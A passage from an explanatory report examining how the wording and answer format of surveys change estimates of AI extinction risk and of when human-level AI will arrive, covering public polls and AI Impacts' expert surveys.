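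The last possibility is that the list improved people's forecasts, as Karger intended. If so, the 2% was a mistake, and respondents had meant something far smaller all along. But if people had learned to use small numbers, their answers should not depend heavily on which examples they see, and at least some respondents' answers did. A fairer test would use the same two forms to ask about rare events of known frequency, such as deaths from falling fridges. If the list brought those answers closer to the true frequencies, there would be some reason to prefer the smaller figure for AI as well.

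For now, neither figure deserves to be called the public's estimate without a description of the form that produced it.

### Percentages in a second survey

In June 2023, the think tank Rethink Priorities asked 2,407 US adults how likely it was that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The median answer was 15%, more than seven times the institute's figure of 2%. Both surveys asked about the same event and deadline, used the same percentage scale, and recruited through Prolific.

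Other differences must therefore explain the gap. Rethink Priorities adjusted its results to represent all US adults, while the institute surveyed only graduates, many of them British. AI had also received far more publicity by mid-2023. Rethink Priorities mainly wanted to know what people thought of a statement from the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, which called for treating the risk of extinction from AI as a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Prominent AI researchers and executives had signed the statement, so respondents who read it before giving their percentage had just learned that experts took the danger seriously.

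The answers were also spread very unevenly around the median of 15%. The most common answer was about 1%, and 13% of people said there was no chance at all, but a long tail of high answers pulled the mean up to 26%. A journalist could truthfully report that the typical American says 1%, 15% or 26%, depending on whether they used the mode, median or mean. Some of the high answers may have come from people who wrote 50% because they had no idea. Rethink Priorities recommends showing the whole distribution and warns that the answers could be very sensitive to the question's wording and the response options.

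### Words for likelihood

Two months earlier, Rethink Priorities had asked a similar sample of 2,444 US adults to answer in words. It estimated that 9% of the population thought AI was at least "moderately likely" to cause human extinction within 10 years, and 22% within 50 years. That increase reflects the longer deadline, not the answer format.

The two polls by Rethink Priorities are unusually easy to compare because it recruited people through the same site and adjusted the results the same way for both. In April, 46% of people chose "not at all likely" when asked about extinction in the next 50 years. In June, when the deadline was 2100, only 13% gave a probability of zero. The later deadline and the publicity around the Center for AI Safety's statement may account for some of the difference. But many people who choose "not at all likely" probably mean that the chance is small, and would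 give a positive number if asked for one.

In April, 46% of respondents chose "not at all likely" for the 50-year period and 22% chose "moderately likely" or above, so the median answer was "only slightly likely". In June, the median answer was 15%. If both answers express roughly the same belief, then many people write 15% when they mean that something is unlikely but possible, and Khan's answer would be quite ordinary.

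Rethink Priorities designed its April question partly in response to a YouGov poll that gave no deadline. In that poll, 17% of Americans said it was "very likely" that AI would cause human extinction and another 27% said "somewhat likely". Together they make up 44%, twice what Rethink Priorities found for the next 50 years. Rethink Priorities explains the gap by saying that, without a deadline, people may have been thinking of the very distant future. The labels could matter too, since YouGov's "somewhat likely" is arguably a weaker claim than Rethink Priorities' "moderately likely".

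In 2023, YouGov also asked 20,810 US adults how concerned they were that AI would end the human race; 19% were very concerned and 27% somewhat concerned. These figures are similar to those for likelihood, but they don't measure probability, because a person can reasonably be very concerned about a 1% chance of everyone dying. Rethink Priorities pointed out that people might have answered according to how likely they thought extinction was, how bad it would be or how anxious they felt. When it asked how much people worried about AI's negative effects in daily life, 72% said only a little or not at all.

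In a later YouGov poll, 41% of respondents were very or somewhat concerned that "a technology" would end the human race. That is a smaller share than in the earlier poll, even though this broader question includes AI. Opinion may have changed between the two polls, or the word "AI" may bring to mind a specific danger that "a technology" doesn't. The second explanation would fit the experiments in which people judged a more detailed description to be more probable.

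### Majorities who expect AI to destroy humanity

Yahoo/YouGov (2025) asked 1,770 US adults in late October 2025 to answer in words rather than percentages, and 53% called it somewhat or very likely that AI would destroy humanity, according to SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026). This doesn't show that most Americans put the probability above one half, because "somewhat likely" has no fixed value. In the earlier Rethink Priorities poll, which asked for percentages, half of the public answered 15% or less.

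Other answers in the same poll are a further reason for caution. 63% of respondents thought it somewhat or very likely that AI would become too advanced for humans to control. Yet Android Central, a technology news site, reports that 61% thought it somewhat or very likely that AI would keep improving but never surpass human intelligence. If the same people answered both questions, at least 24% of them rated both outcomes at least somewhat likely. Both could happen, since a machine needn't be smarter than people to escape their control, but few respondents are likely to have reasoned this way. Some probably considered each statement separately and found both plausible.

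In September 2026, a few days after Hubinger's post, Public First polled 2,064 US adults for POLITICO about the risk that advanced AI will someday destroy humanity. SmarterArticles reports that 17% called this outcome almost certain, 20% saw a significant risk and 26% a moderate one. It adds these to get 63% and concludes that belief in the danger had risen.

The conclusion doesn't follow from these two polls. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 5% could well call that a moderate risk without thinking extinction even somewhat likely. If only the top two answers are comparable to "somewhat or very likely", belief fell from 53% to 37%. The September warnings may well have frightened people, but measuring that would require asking the same question before and after them.

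Adding a condition to a question can also produce large numbers. The Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, reported that half of Americans think it very likely that advanced AI will cause significant harm to humanity if companies develop it without proper safeguards. This is nearly three times the 17% who told YouGov in 2023 that extinction was very likely. But significant harm includes much besides extinction, and someone who expects companies to use proper safeguards can agree with the statement without expecting any harm.

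### Asking people to name the causes

All these questions mention AI, so they can't show how many people would have thought of it themselves. Rethink Priorities' *British Public Perception of Existential Risks* (2024) instead asked 1,452 adults in Great Britain to write down the three things most likely to lead to humanity's extinction in the next 100 years, and adjusted the answers to represent the adult population. Only 9% named AI. When YouGov let people choose up to three threats from a list in 2023, 17% chose "AI/robots".

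| Cause | Written in by respondents | Chosen from YouGov's list |
|---|---|---|
| Climate change | 58% | 38% |
| Nuclear war or weapons | 42% | 55% |
| Pandemics | 37% | 29% |
| Asteroids and other cosmic events | 25% | 20% |
| AI | 9% | 17% |

The list probably raised AI's figure by more than the table suggests. Nearly everyone in the British survey gave three answers, while people in YouGov's poll seem to have chosen about two on average, which should have made YouGov's percentages lower. They were lower for climate change, pandemics and cosmic events, but the figure for AI was almost twice as high. AI made up roughly 3% of all answers in the British survey and more than 8% in YouGov's poll.

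Rethink Priorities suggests two reasons for this. AI may not occur to people until they see it on a list, or they may think of it but leave it out for fear of looking silly. In its April 2023 poll, it had looked for such embarrassment by asking respondents to guess what share of Americans would call extinction by AI within 10 years at least moderately likely. The median guess was about 13%, while 9% of respondents called it at least moderately likely themselves. The difference could mean that a few people hid their own view and attributed it to others, but respondents might equally have misjudged what others think.

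Rethink Priorities used an AI model to sort the written answers and then checked the results by hand. It counted answers that said only "technology" separately from those that named AI. Two earlier surveys by the Existential Risk Observatory also let people write their own answers, and 7% of American and 11% of Dutch respondents named AI, so the British figure is not an outlier.

These percentages can't be converted into a probability of extinction. Someone who puts the risk from AI at 10% will leave it out if three other threats seem worse, and someone who considers extinction practically impossible still has to name three threats. The number of threats people can pick also affects the results. In its April 2023 poll, Rethink Priorities asked people to pick the single most likely cause, and 4% picked AI while 42% picked nuclear war. In the same sample, 22% thought extinction by AI was at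 least moderately likely within 50 years, so the 4% result alone doesn't show that the public dismissed the danger.

### Numerical categories at a Harvard talk

Some surveys ask people to choose between ranges of percentages. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports on a survey of the audience at Nate Soares's Harvard talk about his book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Soares is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which warns that advanced AI is likely to kill everyone. Of about 180 attendees, 89 completed the survey both before and after the event. Their median answer was 40–60% before and 60–80% after.

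Kestin and Soares asked about extinction "or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", which is a wider event than extinction alone. They took the question from a 2023 survey of AI researchers, whose median answer was 5%, and made two changes. They told people to assume that AI companies would proceed largely without outside interference, and they had people choose from seven categories instead of filling in a number.

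The lowest category was "under 5%", labelled "very unlikely or impossible". The experts' 3%, the superforecasters' 0.38% and both of the public's medians for extinction by AI in the XPT would all have fallen into it. For their averages, Kestin and Soares counted everyone in this category as 2.5%. An increase from 1% to 4% during the talk would therefore have shown up as no change, while one from 39% to 41% would have counted as 20 points.

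The labels may also have steered people who think in words. Someone who considered the outcome unlikely but had no number in mind would find "unlikely" next to 5–20%. Six of the seven categories start at 5% or higher, and the middle one is "roughly a coin flip". Ticking boxes at random would give an average of 50%, and the audience's mean before the talk was 50.5%. The audience surely wasn't answering at random, and 93% already agreed that the risk should be a global priority. But on this form, people with strong convictions and people who know nothing about the subject can produce the same average, so the mean is poor evidence of what the audience believed.

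The increase during the event is better evidence of a change. The same people answered the same question on the same form, so the categories can't explain why 29 of them moved up and only 6 moved down. As Kestin and Soares acknowledge, some may have felt pressure to agree after hearing the speaker's case.

Comparing the audience's 50% with the researchers' 5% is much harder. Kestin and Soares list several possible reasons for the difference, including the audience's interest in the subject, the added assumption, the categories, and more than two years of progress in AI. Their data can't show how much each of these contributed.

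### Why randomised wording is better evidence

The same difficulty affects nearly every comparison between polls. Pollsters who use different formats usually also survey different people at different times, and often name a different event. Results can differ widely even when the wording is the same. About 40% of Harvard undergraduates agreed in 2024 with the Center for AI Safety's statement that the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, compared with 59% of US adults in the Rethink Priorities poll, 70% of US voters in a YouGov poll in July 2023 and 93% of the audience at Soares's talk before it began. If each group had answered in a different format, readers could easily have attributed the 53-point gap to the format.

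Rethink Priorities also compared formats within its own sample. It asked everyone both whether they agreed with the statement and whether they supported it, and varied which question came first. The results were 59% and 58%, so this change made almost no difference. Comparing one pollster's "agree" result with another's "support" result could not have shown this.

The institute's "1 in X" survey is stronger evidence than a comparison between polls because the same group answered both times, so a difference in who took part can't easily explain a 600,000-fold fall. But everyone saw the percentage format first and the list second, so the effect of the new format can't be separated from the effect of answering a second time.

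Pollsters can avoid both problems by randomly assigning respondents to different versions of a question. Yahoo/YouGov did this in its October 2025 poll, though not for a question about AI. It asked a random half of its sample whether they approved of demolishing the East Wing of the White House, and asked the other half the same question after a quotation from President Trump praising the project. Approval was 26% in both halves, and disapproval was 57% without the quotation and 59% with it, a difference well within sampling error. Because random assignment made the two halves otherwise alike, the quotation evidently had little or no effect. A pollster could use the same method to ask one half for a percentage and the other for a "1 in X" figure, with no examples for either. If the scale alone accounts for even a small part of the fall from 2% to 1 in 30 million, a few hundred people would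 be enough to detect it.

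## Randomised wording in surveys of AI researchers

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California, has randomly assigned respondents different wordings of a question about human extinction in its Expert Survey on Progress in AI. It ran the survey in 2016, 2022 and 2023 among researchers who had recently published at leading AI conferences. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) report in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* that for the 2023 survey they emailed about 20,000 people, offered them $50 each and heard back from 2,778, or 15% of those they reached.

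At several points, the survey software randomly picked one of several topics or wordings for each respondent. The organisers explain in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that this let them cover more topics without making the survey longer, and check whether apparently unimportant changes of wording affected the answers.

Near the end of the survey, each respondent got one of three questions about extinction. All three asked "What probability do you put on" some cause "causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". About half of the respondents got the general question, where the cause was "future AI advances". A quarter got the loss-of-control question, where it was "human inability to control future advanced AI systems". The remaining quarter got the 100-year question, which was the general question with "within the next 100 years" added at the end. All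 respondents typed in their own number.

| Question | Respondents, 2023 | Median, 2023 | Mean, 2023 | Respondents, 2022 | Median, 2022 | Mean, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 149 | 5% | 15.7% |
| Loss of control | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 162 | 10% | 20.5% |
| 100-year | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | not asked | – | – |

The answers behind these medians varied widely. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, notes that the middle 90% of answers to the general question ran from 0% to 70%. A minority of high answers pulls the mean up to three times the median.

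### A part that came out likelier than the whole

Loss of control is only one way AI could cause a catastrophe. Somebody might use an obedient AI to design a pathogen, or governments might fight a war with automated weapons that work as intended. The general question covers all of these, so a consistent researcher's answer to it must be at least as high as their answer for loss of control. The two answers could be equal if the researcher thinks loss of control is the only serious danger. Yet the median for loss of control was twice as high as the median for the general question, and the mean was 3.2 percentage points higher.

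No respondent saw more than one version of the question, so no individual contradicted themselves. The versions were assigned at random, so only chance could have made the people who got the loss-of-control question more worried to start with, and chance is a poor explanation here. The gap between the 2023 means is about 2.7 times its standard error (roughly the gap that chance typically produces between groups like these). If the wording made no difference, a gap this large would appear in fewer than one in a hundred surveys. The 2022 gap could be due to chance on its own, with only about 150 people per question, but it goes in the same direction.

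The doubling of the median exaggerates how much the answers changed. People tend to answer in round numbers, as the forecasters in the Good Judgment Project did. If many choose 5% or 10% and few choose anything in between, the median stays at 5% until about half the group answers 10% or more, then jumps to 10%. On the loss-of-control question, 51.4% of respondents answered 10% or more, and the lowest share on any of the three questions was 41.2%. So the median doubled when at most about ten more people in every hundred answered 10% or more. The mean, which doesn't jump in this way, rose by only a fifth.

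Still, the wording seems to have affected more than the people near the middle. The middle half of the answers spanned 19 percentage points on the general question and 29 on the loss-of-control question. If people were using round numbers, those ranges were probably 1% to 20% and 1% to 30%. The more worried researchers apparently gave higher numbers when the question named loss of control, while the doubters stayed at about 1%. (A doubter whose estimate rose by a fifth, from 1% to 1.2%, would probably have written 1% anyway.)

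Support theory predicts a rise of this kind, though the effect was far smaller than the tripling in professional forecasters' probability estimates when a question mentioned a Soviet invasion of Poland. The smaller effect makes sense if most AI researchers already think of humans losing control of AI when they read about "future AI advances" causing extinction, because mentioning it would then add little.

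Some respondents may have given a higher answer to the loss-of-control question than to the general question because they read it as conditional. "Human inability to control future advanced AI systems" can be read as describing something that will happen, so they may have taken the inability for granted and estimated only how likely it is to end in catastrophe. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that humans will be unable to control such systems, a 10% chance of catastrophe if so, and no risk otherwise. They could consistently answer 5% to the general question and 10% to the loss-of-control question.

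The published results can't separate this reading from the effect of naming a cause. Researchers could separate the two by asking "What probability do you put on humans losing control of advanced AI systems, and this causing…", which makes it clear that the loss of control is itself uncertain. If the answers were still higher than those to the general question, the conditional reading would be a much weaker explanation. Researchers could also ask about other causes, such as deliberate misuse, and check whether the answers for separate causes added up to more than the answer for all of them together.

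AI Impacts argues that its finding holds across the different wordings, because researchers who put the risk at 5% or more within 100 years must also put the risk over all time at 5% or more. That reasoning is sound, but it applies equally to the loss-of-control question, read as the organisers intended. If half of researchers put the risk from that one cause at 10% or more, at least half should put the total risk at 10% or more. The median answer to the general question should therefore have been at least 10%, but it was 5%. Both medians indicate that researchers take the risk seriously, but they give different estimates of its size.

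In the same survey, Grace and colleagues asked how much society should prioritise "AI safety research", using two definitions of the term. One definition included an extra example about reducing bias in AI models, but the answers were practically the same under both.

### A deadline that hardly lowered the answer

Adding "within the next 100 years" to the question makes the event narrower, so it should lower the estimate or leave it unchanged. The median stayed at 5%, and the mean fell from 16.2% to 14.4%. That drop is about 1.7 standard errors and could easily be due to chance. The data are consistent with anything from no true fall to one of nearly four percentage points.

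The researchers may believe that if AI causes a catastrophe, it will do so before the deadline. Their combined forecast gave a 50% chance that machines would be able to outperform humans at every task by 2047, which leaves more than seventy years for the consequences to occur. Someone who expects this has little reason to lower their answer because of the deadline.

Respondents may also have hardly noticed the deadline, or those who got the general question may not have been thinking more than a century ahead. In either case, the similar answers would be weak evidence of when researchers expect the danger. A shorter deadline would help distinguish these explanations. If a random group were given the deadline "within the next 20 years" and still answered about 14% on average, inattention would seem likely, because many researchers expect human-level AI to take longer than that.

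The unchanged median, like the doubling, adds little here because so many people answered 5% that the median could have stayed there even if some people lowered their answers. The mean is more informative. The sceptics in the Forecasting Research Institute's later project seem to have expected most of the danger after 2100. If many AI researchers had shared that view when they read the general question, a 100-year limit should have lowered the mean much more than it did.

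### Extinction and disempowerment in one question

All three questions combine extinction with disempowerment, which people could survive. AI Impacts chose the broader wording to include scenarios that are effectively the end of humanity even if some humans are still alive.

The phrase "permanent and severe disempowerment" leaves respondents to decide what counts. A world in which machines keep a few humans in captivity clearly qualifies. A world in which people live comfortably while AI systems make all the important decisions, and nobody can take the power back, is less clear. Some researchers may call that disempowerment and others a good outcome, so two people who expect the same future could give very different probabilities.

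Every version of the question combines extinction with disempowerment, so comparing the versions can't show how much of the 5% is for extinction. Someone who answers 5% might mean 4% for extinction and 1% for disempowerment, or the reverse. AI Impacts acknowledges this, and says there is some evidence that the share for extinction is low, because some respondents described other kinds of disaster in their comments and AI researchers often seem more concerned about issues other than extinction. It adds that "extinction" and "disempowerment" may bring different causes to mind, which would make it even more misleading to shorten the result to "risk of extinction".

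The organisers have sometimes described the question as being about extinction alone, although it also covers disempowerment. Grace and colleagues present these results under the heading "How likely is AI to cause human extinction?", and a reader who looks only at the heading and the numbers will conclude that the typical AI researcher sees a 5% chance of everyone dying. This affects comparisons with the XPT, whose domain experts gave a median of 3% for extinction alone by 2100. A researcher who answers 5% for extinction or disempowerment could agree exactly with those experts, assigning 3% to extinction and 2% to disempowerment that people survive.

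A fourth version of the question, without the words about disempowerment, would do much to settle the matter. With about 650 respondents, as many as got the 100-year question, the survey would have a good chance of detecting a fall of three percentage points in the mean. The mean might even rise if "human extinction" brings a more vivid disaster to mind than the longer phrase does. That would be another case of respondents giving a specific outcome a higher probability than a broader one that includes it.

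### The older question with five outcomes

The 2016 survey didn't include any of these three questions. Its evidence on extinction comes from a different question, which AI Impacts has kept in every survey since. Respondents assume that "high-level machine intelligence" (machines that can, unaided, do every task better and more cheaply than human workers) will exist at some point. They then divide 100% probability among five kinds of long-run impact on humanity, from extremely good to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)".

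The median for "extremely bad" was 5% in all three surveys. Grace and colleagues note that this is close to the answers to the extinction questions, and suggest that by "extremely bad" respondents mostly meant extinction or comparable disempowerment. However, the means in 2023 were further apart, at 9% for "extremely bad" and 16.2% for the general extinction question.

The five-outcome question produced lower answers, although two of its features should have made them higher. Its "extremely bad" outcome is at least as broad as "extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", and may well include disasters that humanity would recover from. Respondents also answer it on the assumption that high-level machine intelligence will exist, which removes one reason for a low answer.

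One possible cause is that the five answers have to add up to 100%. Respondents who must also assign probability to four other outcomes may give less to the worst one. Those who have no idea might write 50% on the general question, meaning "fifty-fifty", but would be more likely to put 20% on each of five outcomes. If one respondent in ten did this, it would account for three points of the seven-point gap between the means while hardly affecting the medians.

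The 2022 results make it hard to attribute the whole gap between the two questions to answer format. That year, the mean for "extremely bad" was 14%, not far below the 15.7% on the general question. In 2023 it fell to 9%, while the mean on the general question rose slightly. Both formats stayed the same, so something else must have changed. AI Impacts had expanded the survey from two publication venues to six, but the journal version of *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports that respondents from the added venues had similar opinions to the rest. The 2022 mean on the general question is also uncertain by about 3.5 points either way because few people answered it, so the real gap that year may have been larger.

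The order of the questions is another reason to be cautious about the matching medians. Respondents answered the five-outcome question fairly early and the extinction question at the end. By then they had already given a probability for an outcome described as "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)", and some probably repeated that number to be consistent. AI Impacts describes the result as robust across four versions of the question, but each person answered two of them, so they are not four independent checks.

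One clear advantage of the five-outcome format is that it shows what else a worried person expects. In 2023, 68% of respondents thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones, but nearly half of this group gave extremely bad outcomes a probability of at least 5%. A reader who saw only their answers to an extinction question could easily mistake them for pessimists.

### Does the wording inflate the risk?

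Some AI researchers think the survey's questions encourage alarming answers. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, objects that many of the questions take an existential-risk perspective. He also criticises the survey for telling respondents to assume that high-level machine intelligence will be built, which not every researcher believes. Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher, complains that the survey invites people to speculate about extinction without specifying how it would happen.

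The five-outcome question tells respondents to make the assumption Dietterich discusses, but the three extinction questions don't. Respondents gave higher average probabilities on those three, so the assumption can't explain the survey's high numbers. Dietterich is right, though, that answers based on an assumption can mislead people who overlook it.

Van Erven's complaint is harder to assess. Vague questions let each respondent imagine a different disaster, which makes the answers difficult to interpret. But specifying the mechanism seems unlikely to lower the estimates, since the loss-of-control question is the only one of the three that names a mechanism, and it got the highest answers.

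Mentioning extinction may also inflate the answers, and every version of the survey mentions it. Even the five-outcome question gives human extinction as its example. The organisers reduced the effect by asking half of the respondents about everyday risks, such as misinformation and inequality, before extinction came up, but respondents still saw the word when they gave their probabilities.

AI Impacts has a stronger reply to the related charge that mainly worried people took part. The invitation didn't mention risk, and about 95% of those who answered at least one question reached the end, so few people can have quit when they saw the questions about extinction. The median among respondents who had thought "a little" or "very little" about the social impact of smarter-than-human machines was also 5%, so campaigners can't be responsible for the headline figure. This evidence is less reassuring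 about the wording, because people who have barely thought about a subject depend most on cues in the question, and these respondents may have come up with their answers on the spot.

AI Impacts also considers whether people who write 5% mean something much smaller, as the Forecasting Research Institute's "1 in X" survey might suggest. It replies that someone who believes the risk is 0.0001%, and feels obliged to enter a whole number, would write 0% or 1%. It also finds it implausible that all the answers of 10%, 20% and 50% were failed attempts to write tiny numbers. These are good arguments against rounding as the explanation. They are weaker against the possibility that people had no exact figure to round and chose a number like 5% because it sounds low, as Lina Khan may have done with 15%.

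The organisers also argue that people who have thought a lot about the subject give similar or somewhat higher probabilities. If reflection led everyone to tiny probabilities, these people should already be giving them. The comparison is suggestive, but people who were already worried are more likely to spend time thinking about AI risk, and this could hide a downward effect of reflection.

Grace and colleagues write that an effect like the one in the "1 in X" survey might apply to AI researchers to some degree, though expertise and quantitative training could weaken it. They also accept that even the average of many answers may be a poor guide to the truth when small changes in wording change the answers a lot, as happened with their questions about dates. There is good evidence that naming a different cause moves AI researchers' average by a few points. But nobody appears to have given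 a random half of them a "1 in X" form, so there is no direct evidence of how far a different scale would move it.

### Later surveys of researchers

AI Impacts ran its survey again in 2024, but it still described the 2024 results as coming soon when the 2023 results appeared in a journal in late 2025. Other teams have since surveyed researchers about the dangers of AI, but their surveys don't produce a probability of extinction.

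A team at University College London asked over 4,000 AI researchers an open question, "What worries you most about AI?", and concluded that existential risk was not what worried them. Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* presents this as a very different story from the familiar warnings. But the result is compatible with a median of 5%. A researcher can put the chance of catastrophe at 5% and still worry most about something that is already happening. In AI Impacts' own 2023 survey, 86% of respondents thought that the spread of false information deserved substantial or extreme concern. (The London team's response rate was also low, at 4% by AI Impacts' account.)

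In 2026, researchers at MIT and the University of Queensland published a study of 272 experts, who assessed a series of AI risks under two scenarios. MIT Sloan reports that the experts placed catastrophic risks far above the levels that society normally tolerates. The risks include the use of AI to design biological weapons, which could cause a catastrophe far short of extinction. Adding up the separate ratings would not give a reliable total risk either, since judging causes one at a time tends to inflate the sum, as it did for the Stanford students.

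*AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, November 2026) reported that more than half of the AI researchers questioned in a survey favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. When AI Impacts asked researchers in 2023 what rate of progress would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, 35% chose a slower one and 38% a faster one. Opinion may well have shifted towards caution in those three years, but preferring a rate of progress is different from favouring a halt. Neither result can be converted into a probability of extinction, since one person may want a slowdown because of a 1% risk of extinction and another because of job losses.

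Kestin and Soares adapted AI Impacts' general question for their Harvard audience, and in November 2026 Kauk put the original wording to 241 large language models. The models' median answer was 10%, double the researchers', but their mean was 10.2%, well below the researchers' 16.2%. Whether the models gave higher or lower estimates than the researchers therefore depends on whether one compares medians or means. The models' answers also varied much less, with the middle 90% between 3.5% and 15.8%.

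These answers are of little use as independent estimates. Kauk thinks they probably echo the models' training data, which may include the researchers' survey itself, and 18% of the models' explanations referred to surveys, experts or forecasters. Kauk also used the same question as the original survey but a different format. The prompt invited as many decimal places as the model needed, asked for a range around the estimate, and listed four possible causes of the catastrophe with examples. If models respond to a list of causes as people do, the list could have raised their estimates.

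The models chose loss of control as the most likely of the four causes in 88% of their answers. To be consistent, a model that answers this way should give a slightly lower probability to the loss-of-control question than to the general one. Kauk used only the general wording, so it is unknown whether the models would instead give the loss-of-control question a higher probability, as the researchers did at the median.

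## Asking for a probability by a date or for the date of a probability

AI Impacts varied the wording of its extinction question, but everyone answered it with a percentage. It also varied the answer format in its questions about when AI will reach certain abilities. Half of the respondents got fixed-year questions, in which they estimated how likely the event was by a given year. The other half got fixed-probability questions, in which they estimated how long the event would take to reach a given probability.

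AI Impacts (2022) had two versions of its survey question about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). The fixed-probability version reads "How many years until you expect: a 10% probability of HLMI existing?" and then asks the same for 50% and 90%. The fixed-year version asks how likely HLMI is to exist in 10, 20 and 40 years.

A fixed-year question gives a year and asks for the probability that HLMI will exist by then. A fixed-probability question gives a probability and asks when the chance that HLMI exists will reach it. Someone with settled beliefs could answer both from a single curve of probability against time. If their curve passes through 50% at 20 years, they should answer "50%" when asked about 20 years and "20 years" when asked about 50%. Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017), in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, therefore call the two formats logically equivalent,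 except that they sample different points on the curve. If the two formats produce different curves, the difference is a format effect.

### Fixed-year questions produce later dates

The table gives the median answers about HLMI in two of the surveys. The 2016 figures come from AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016), and the 2023 figures come from *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024), which reanalyses the raw answers.

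| Question | Median, 2016 | Median, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Years until HLMI is 10% likely | 15 | 5 |
| Years until HLMI is 50% likely | 40 | 20 |
| Years until HLMI is 90% likely | 100 | 50 |
| Probability of HLMI within 10 years | 1% | 10% |
| Probability of HLMI within 20 years | 10% | 30% |
| Probability of HLMI within 40 years | 30% | 50% |

In 2016, researchers asked when HLMI would become 50% likely (the fixed-probability format) said in 40 years, while those asked how likely it was within 40 years (the fixed-year format) said 30%. This comparison is possible because of a typing error: the organisers had meant to ask about 50 years, but they kept the mistake in later surveys for consistency. In 2023, the fixed-probability group reached 50% at 20 years and the fixed-year group at 40. In both surveys, at the date where the two formats can be compared directly, the odds of HLMI were about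 2.3 times as high in the fixed-probability format.

Because respondents were randomly assigned to a format, this is a real effect of the format, and it isn't limited to HLMI. Grace, Salvatier and colleagues observed it in all their prediction questions. *Some survey results!* (Grace, 2017) reports that it also mostly appeared when her team tested the questions on online workers beforehand. In 2023, about 85% of the researchers who named a date for a 50% chance of automating retail sales chose 2043 or earlier. If the group asked for probabilities had held the same views, about 85% of them should have given 2043 a probability of at least 50%, but their median was exactly 50%.

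Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth curve to each respondent's three answers, then averaged the probabilities for each year to get a single forecast. In 2023 the average curve reached 50% after 17 years for the fixed-probability group and after 34 years for the fixed-year group. They gave both formats equal weight because they don't know which is more accurate, and arrived at 2047. The forecast would have been about 2040 using only the fixed-probability format, or about 2057 using only the fixed-year format.

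Combining the two formats is a sensible way to handle ignorance, but it makes comparisons with other surveys risky. The combined forecast in 2022 was 37 years, and with the same mixture of formats in 2023 it moved 13 years closer. A reader who compared the 2022 figure with a 2023 survey that used only fixed years would have seen a fall of three years and concluded that opinion had hardly moved.

These dates varied more with where researchers took their first degree than with the question format. In 2016, after adjusting for seniority, citations, gender and region, Grace, Salvatier and colleagues estimated an effect equivalent to about 29% fewer years in the fixed-probability format, though the data were consistent with anything from almost no reduction to a reduction of about half. Researchers with first degrees from North America gave nearly three times as many years as those with first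 degrees from Asia.

Nobody has established why asking about fixed years leads to later dates. One possibility is that asking when something will become 90% likely suggests that it will, whereas people asked about a fixed year can answer 0%. The named years could also act as anchors, if people treat 10, 20 and 40 years as a range over which the probability ought to start low. Researchers could test the anchoring explanation by asking another group about 20, 50 and 100 years and checking whether the answers for year 20 change.

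AI systems have since reached some of the survey's milestones, so the forecasts can be partly checked for accuracy. But if progress is faster than most respondents forecast, the fixed-probability format will score better simply because it produces earlier dates, which would be weak evidence that it helps people think.

### Every task or every job

Changing the wording produces a larger discrepancy. Instead of being asked about HLMI, some respondents estimated when "full automation of labor" would arrive, meaning that machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. Machines that can do every task can presumably do every job, so full automation should come no later than HLMI, but researchers in all three surveys put it decades later.

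| Survey | 50% chance of HLMI | 50% chance of full automation of labor | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2138 | 77 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |

In the 2016 survey's fixed-year format, the median probability within 20 years was 10% for HLMI and 0.01% for full automation, a thousandfold difference. In 2023 the figures were 30% and 2%. The odds still differed by a factor of 21, much more than the format effect of 2.3.

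Grace and colleagues don't know what explains the gap, and they are cautious about attributing it to presentation because the questions differ in more than one way. Only the HLMI question included the assumption that science would continue without major disruption. Someone who expects a devastating war could consistently give a later date for full automation, but only a very pessimistic person would add 69 years for that reason. Some respondents may also have considered physical work only when they read about occupations, or may have estimated when employers would adopt the machines, despite being instructed to consider only feasibility.

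The order of the questions could also matter. Before estimating full automation, respondents gave dates for the automation of truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then of an occupation they chose because they expected it to be among the last to be automated. This makes people think of obstacles, so support theory would predict later dates for full automation.

Even the answers about single jobs conflict with those about HLMI. In 2016, the median date for a 50% chance of automating AI research was 50 years away, but the median for HLMI, which covers every task, was 40. The answers about jobs weren't fully consistent with each other either. Respondents gave a median of 100 years for an occupation they had picked as one that would be automated late and 90 years for all occupations, even though all occupations include that one.

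People who cite the survey seldom mention any of this. Adamczewski looked at 20 articles that cited the 2023 results. Seven gave a date for HLMI or full automation, of which six gave only the HLMI date and one gave both. He recommends pooling the two questions with equal weight, which (using medians instead of averages) gives a 20% chance by 2048, 50% by 2073 and 80% by 2103. A pooled figure is harder to cherry-pick, but it hides the gap between the answers to the two questions, which is the most striking thing about them. Adamczewski himself allows that a purist might call expert opinion on the matter undefined. Quoting both dates seems better where there is room.

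The gap could affect extinction estimates indirectly. Suppose a researcher thinks that AI can kill everyone only once it can do everything people do. The HLMI answers put the probability of such machines by 2100 above 50%, while the full-automation answers put it below 50%. The answer to a survey question about extinction by 2100 might therefore depend on whether the HLMI question or the full-automation question came just before it.

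### Which format is more reliable

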